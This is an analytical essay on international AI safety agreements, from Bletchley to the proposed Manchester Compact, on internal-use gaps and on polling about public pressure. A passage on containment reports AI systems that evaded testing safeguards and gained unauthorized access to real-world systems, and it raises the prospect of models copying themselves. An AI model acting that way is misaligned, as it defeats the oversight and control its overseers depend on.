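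CeSIA criticizes the Paris Call as weak, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that it contains no shared risk limits. The criticism is fair, because companies agreed to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", although five of the first six governments to sign had called for mandatory testing seven weeks earlier. The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, but this requires little in a country that has no such standards. The reference to verification also varies between versions of the text. The French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, as does the Dutch version, but the Canadian version does not.

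The signatories argue that no government or company can manage these risks alone. President Emmanuel Macron said that AI already posed real risks to collective security, and that everyone at the meeting had accepted commitments on evaluation, warnings and responsibility. The signatories describe their work as laying foundations and cite the Seoul commitments and the September appeal as earlier contributions. Two safety groups, LawZero and SaferAI, also endorsed the Paris Call. They would have had good reason to withhold their endorsement if they expected it to weaken support for stricter rules.

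Burnham proposed another agreement, the Manchester Compact, on 30 November, and Britain hopes to conclude it during its 2027 G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the main aims, which are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The compact is still a proposal, but the United States and China both belong to the G20, so it could bring back the broad participation of Bletchley with more specific duties.

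| Agreement | Who accepted it | Main duties | Deadline | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Study the risks together | None, apart from further summits | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Set risk limits, and do not develop or release models that exceed them | February 2025, for publishing the frameworks | Left to each company |
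| Paris statement, February 2025 | 60 countries, without the US or Britain | General principles | None | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Trump and executives of six companies | Internal controls and a board committee to review audits | None announced | An external auditor |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six governments and ten companies at first | Disclose risks, build shutdown mechanisms, share warnings | None | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |
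| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Nobody yet | Keep humans in control, disclose risks, report incidents | Britain hopes for agreement in 2027 | Independent experts |

The duties have become more specific, but not steadily more demanding. Only the Seoul commitments, made in 2024, include a promise not to develop a model that is too dangerous. Outside checks have improved somewhat, from none at Bletchley to an auditor for each company. The Paris Call draws openly on earlier texts, which is modest evidence for the stepping-stone reading. But most of the progress since Seoul came within a few weeks of the alarm of September 2026, which fits the no-effect reading at least as well.

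### Early access under the US framework

The United States already had a separate arrangement for models that were nearly ready for release. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

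If so, the framework has changed companies' behaviour more than its wording requires. That makes it deeper than the Paris Call by Downs's standard, even though both are formally voluntary. But The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. This secrecy makes it a poor stepping stone, because other governments cannot copy criteria they have not seen and Congress would find it hard to write them into law. A later president could also easily abandon the framework.

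### Unreleased models and underground tests

The 1963 test ban moved American and Soviet tests underground without ending them. Rules on the release of AI models could have a similar effect, because a company can use a model internally long before it offers it to customers.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January, starts using it to build the next model the following day and plans to release it on 1 May. Officials who get access 30 days before release first see the model on 1 April, after it has been helping to build its successor for three months. If they find a serious danger, they can ask the company to delay the release, but the model will already have contributed to its successor.

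Models can also matter to the outside world before they are released. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased versions of its Claude model had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, although the attack requires an impractical amount of computing power. According to reporting that VandeHei and Allen cite, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones.

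The agreements do cover some internal work. The Seoul commitments apply to development, and the Paris Call's shutdown mechanisms apply during training. But the companies mostly decide how to carry out these promises, and the American government has intervened mainly when companies wanted to release something.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a way to close part of this gap. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training as well as release. In the example above, the model could not begin work on its successor until March or April. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested shared limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before passing each threshold. Both proposals would set deeper limits because they would restrict the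 development of more capable AI.

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain development as well as deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If this is right, a lack of verification is a weaker excuse for regulating only deployment than it was for leaving underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. But auditors would still need access to valuable secrets, and a rival government would be much less welcome in a company's computing centre than a domestic regulator.

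The comparison with underground testing fails in some important ways. Underground tests gave weapons designers most of what they wanted from atmospheric ones. But an AI company that cannot release a model loses revenue that might have funded its next one, so restrictions on release can slow development. The effect would be smaller for a company with patient investors, or one whose internal models greatly speed up its research.

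Private companies also do most AI development, whereas the governments that signed the 1963 treaty controlled the tests themselves. This makes it harder for a government to know what is happening, but it can restrict an activity without giving up its own weapons programme. Some of the companies want restrictions, whereas the Joint Chiefs of 1963 wanted as few as possible on testing. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

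Opponents doubt the companies' motives. David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb its fixed costs and start-ups can't. Congress could answer part of this objection by applying the rules only to the most expensive models. But that would exempt smaller models that anyone can download and alter, which also worry some safety advocates.

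An internal AI model may also be harder to contain than an underground explosion. The leaders who signed the September appeal pointed to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. Underground nuclear tests sometimes vented radioactive material, but an AI model might also copy itself. A rule that doesn't cover internal use may therefore leave the visible harm in place, and people would have less reason to relax.

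The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be how fast the technology changes. The ban on atmospheric explosions still applied when designers improved their warheads, but AI capabilities change within months, so tests that catch today's dangers may miss next year's. The superpowers still had missiles to limit when SALT began six years after the test ban, but six years between AI agreements could cover many generations of models. That makes any delay caused by a partial agreement more harmful.

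### Repeated polls since 2023

Several American pollsters have asked the same questions about AI more than once. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and a second YouGov (2023) poll repeated the question that November, less than three weeks after Bletchley. YouGov (2025) also reports results from March and June 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has tracked workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI since 2023, and Gallup asks every year whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the most recent series, from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

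| Question | Results | Agreements between the polls |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023) | Bletchley Declaration |
| The same question | 43% (November 2023), 37% (March 2025) | Seoul commitments and Paris statement |
| The same question | 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) | No major one |
| Employed people very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 24% (May 2023), 21% (April 2025), 30% (March 2026) | Bletchley, Seoul and Paris before the second poll; the Indian summit before the third |
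| Trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025), 27% (2026) | Depends on the months of the polls |
| Want more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025), 66% (October 2026) | Indian summit, US framework and White House accord |

Concern about extinction fell after Bletchley and again by March 2025. But the first drop was not much larger than sampling error, and the second took 16 months, during which much else happened. The Paris statement came only a month before the March poll, but it is unlikely to have reassured people, because it contained little about safety and the US government had refused to sign it. By June 2025, concern had returned to its November 2023 level.

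Workers' concern about their jobs similarly dipped slightly and then rose by more. The summits probably had little to do with this, since they produced no promise to protect jobs. Many Americans may never have heard of the Seoul commitments, in which case the commitments could not have calmed them.

The Navigator Research poll is the closest test of whether the White House accord weakened public demand for regulation. Its results file is dated 5 October, six days after the signing, and shows support for more regulation up six points since December. Some respondents may have answered before the accord, and the December poll came before the June framework and the alarm of September. Even so, the increase makes it hard to argue that the public was losing interest in stricter rules.

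In another poll from September, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

But worry about AI does not necessarily make it a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll from May and June in which 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Similarly, most Americans in the 1960s supported arms control, but few gave it much attention. The number of people who care enough to vote or protest over AI is probably a better measure of public pressure than the number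 who tell pollsters they are worried.

### Pressure after the White House accord

The White House accord should have had a better chance of calming the public than the earlier agreements. Trump and the executives signed it at a time of alarm about AI, at a meeting meant to address Americans' fears. It included most of the leading American developers, and the pledge experiments suggest that promises by a whole industry reduce demand for laws much more than promises by part of it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

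Trump also tried to remove a more visible grievance, the data centres themselves. He said the executives had agreed to give more support to schools near their data centres or take steps to reduce energy costs, and predicted that data centres would become "very popular". President Nixon had tried something similar when he moved missile defences away from the suburbs. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), published the day before the November elections, reported a poll in which 72% of people opposed an AI data centre in their community.

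The Democrats won both houses of Congress in those elections. AI was more prominent than in any earlier campaign, but it did not decide most races. Before the vote, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters cared most about the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) argues that AI affected some local races and ballot measures, and that groups campaigning for AI safety did well while industry groups did poorly. It considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before, though a bill would still need Trump's signature. If the accord had worked as a safety valve, we would expect politicians to be losing interest in such laws.

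On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Non-nuclear states similarly used the preamble of the partial test ban in the 1960s to demand a full ban. An admission of danger can give outsiders leverage even if the people who made it did not intend to accept a new duty.

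Al Jazeera reports that on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. A week later, Anthropic and OpenAI published their proposals for deeper limits. Both companies had signed the White House accord and the Paris Call, but neither treated them as sufficient. By early December, 11 weeks after Amodei's first appeal, Congress had still passed no new AI law.

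Pressure therefore did not fall soon after the accord. But alarming news about AI kept coming, so pressure might have risen even further without the accord. In 1963, by contrast, the danger of war was receding before the superpowers signed the test ban. A modest agreement may reassure people more in a calm period than when new problems keep reminding them of the risk.

It is also too early to rule out a decline. Rabinowitch noticed the collapse of interest in nuclear disarmament about five months after the test ban was signed. The equivalent date would be the end of February 2027 for the White House accord and April for the Paris Call. By then, repeated polls could show whether people still want stricter rules, and the new Congress will have had a chance to consider them. Data on the number of campaigners, their donations and the amount of news coverage would be even more useful.

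Three years is long enough to judge the immediate effects of the Bletchley summit, and concern about AI clearly survived it. Governments did turn away from safety between the Seoul summit and the Paris summit of February 2025, but this looks more like a change of priorities than a sign that the earlier agreements acted as a safety valve. The main American change followed an election, and Vance wanted to speed up AI development, which is different from believing that those agreements had made it safe.

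### Advocates of a direct treaty

Some campaigners want governments to negotiate deeper limits directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The agreement would cap the computing power developers can use to train AI and require monitoring of large collections of advanced chips.

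The institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, declined to sign an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He explained in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March 2023 essay for Time magazine, that he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. But he also wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none. This objection is milder than the safety-valve reading, since a measure can be far too small without making a larger one less likely.

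Other campaigners think a badly chosen measure could do harm. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the director of CeSIA, helped lead the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urges governments to agree on AI activities and behaviours that should never be allowed. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have backed it since September 2025. When a critic objected that the call did not specify the lines, Segerie agreed that some possible red lines were "pretty useless" and that some might even be "net negative". He pointed out that his group had not been advocating one proposal under discussion, which would have required that AI never make it easier to acquire or use prohibited weapons.

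Segerie also said the call left the details to later negotiations because his own team was unsure about the wording, and he thought a specific line would probably have destroyed the whole project. Even people who want binding limits may begin with a vague request to keep a coalition together. They face the problem in Levy's model from the other side, because supporters who agree on the general idea might leave once they see what a particular limit would require them to give up.

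The campaign is open to intermediate steps. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes a possible route in which governments draft the lines, scientists develop verifiable standards, international forums endorse them, and countries eventually negotiate a binding treaty. The campaign's supporters hoped for a political agreement by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not agreed on any general limit on AI development, and the Manchester Compact, which might include one, is not due until 2027.
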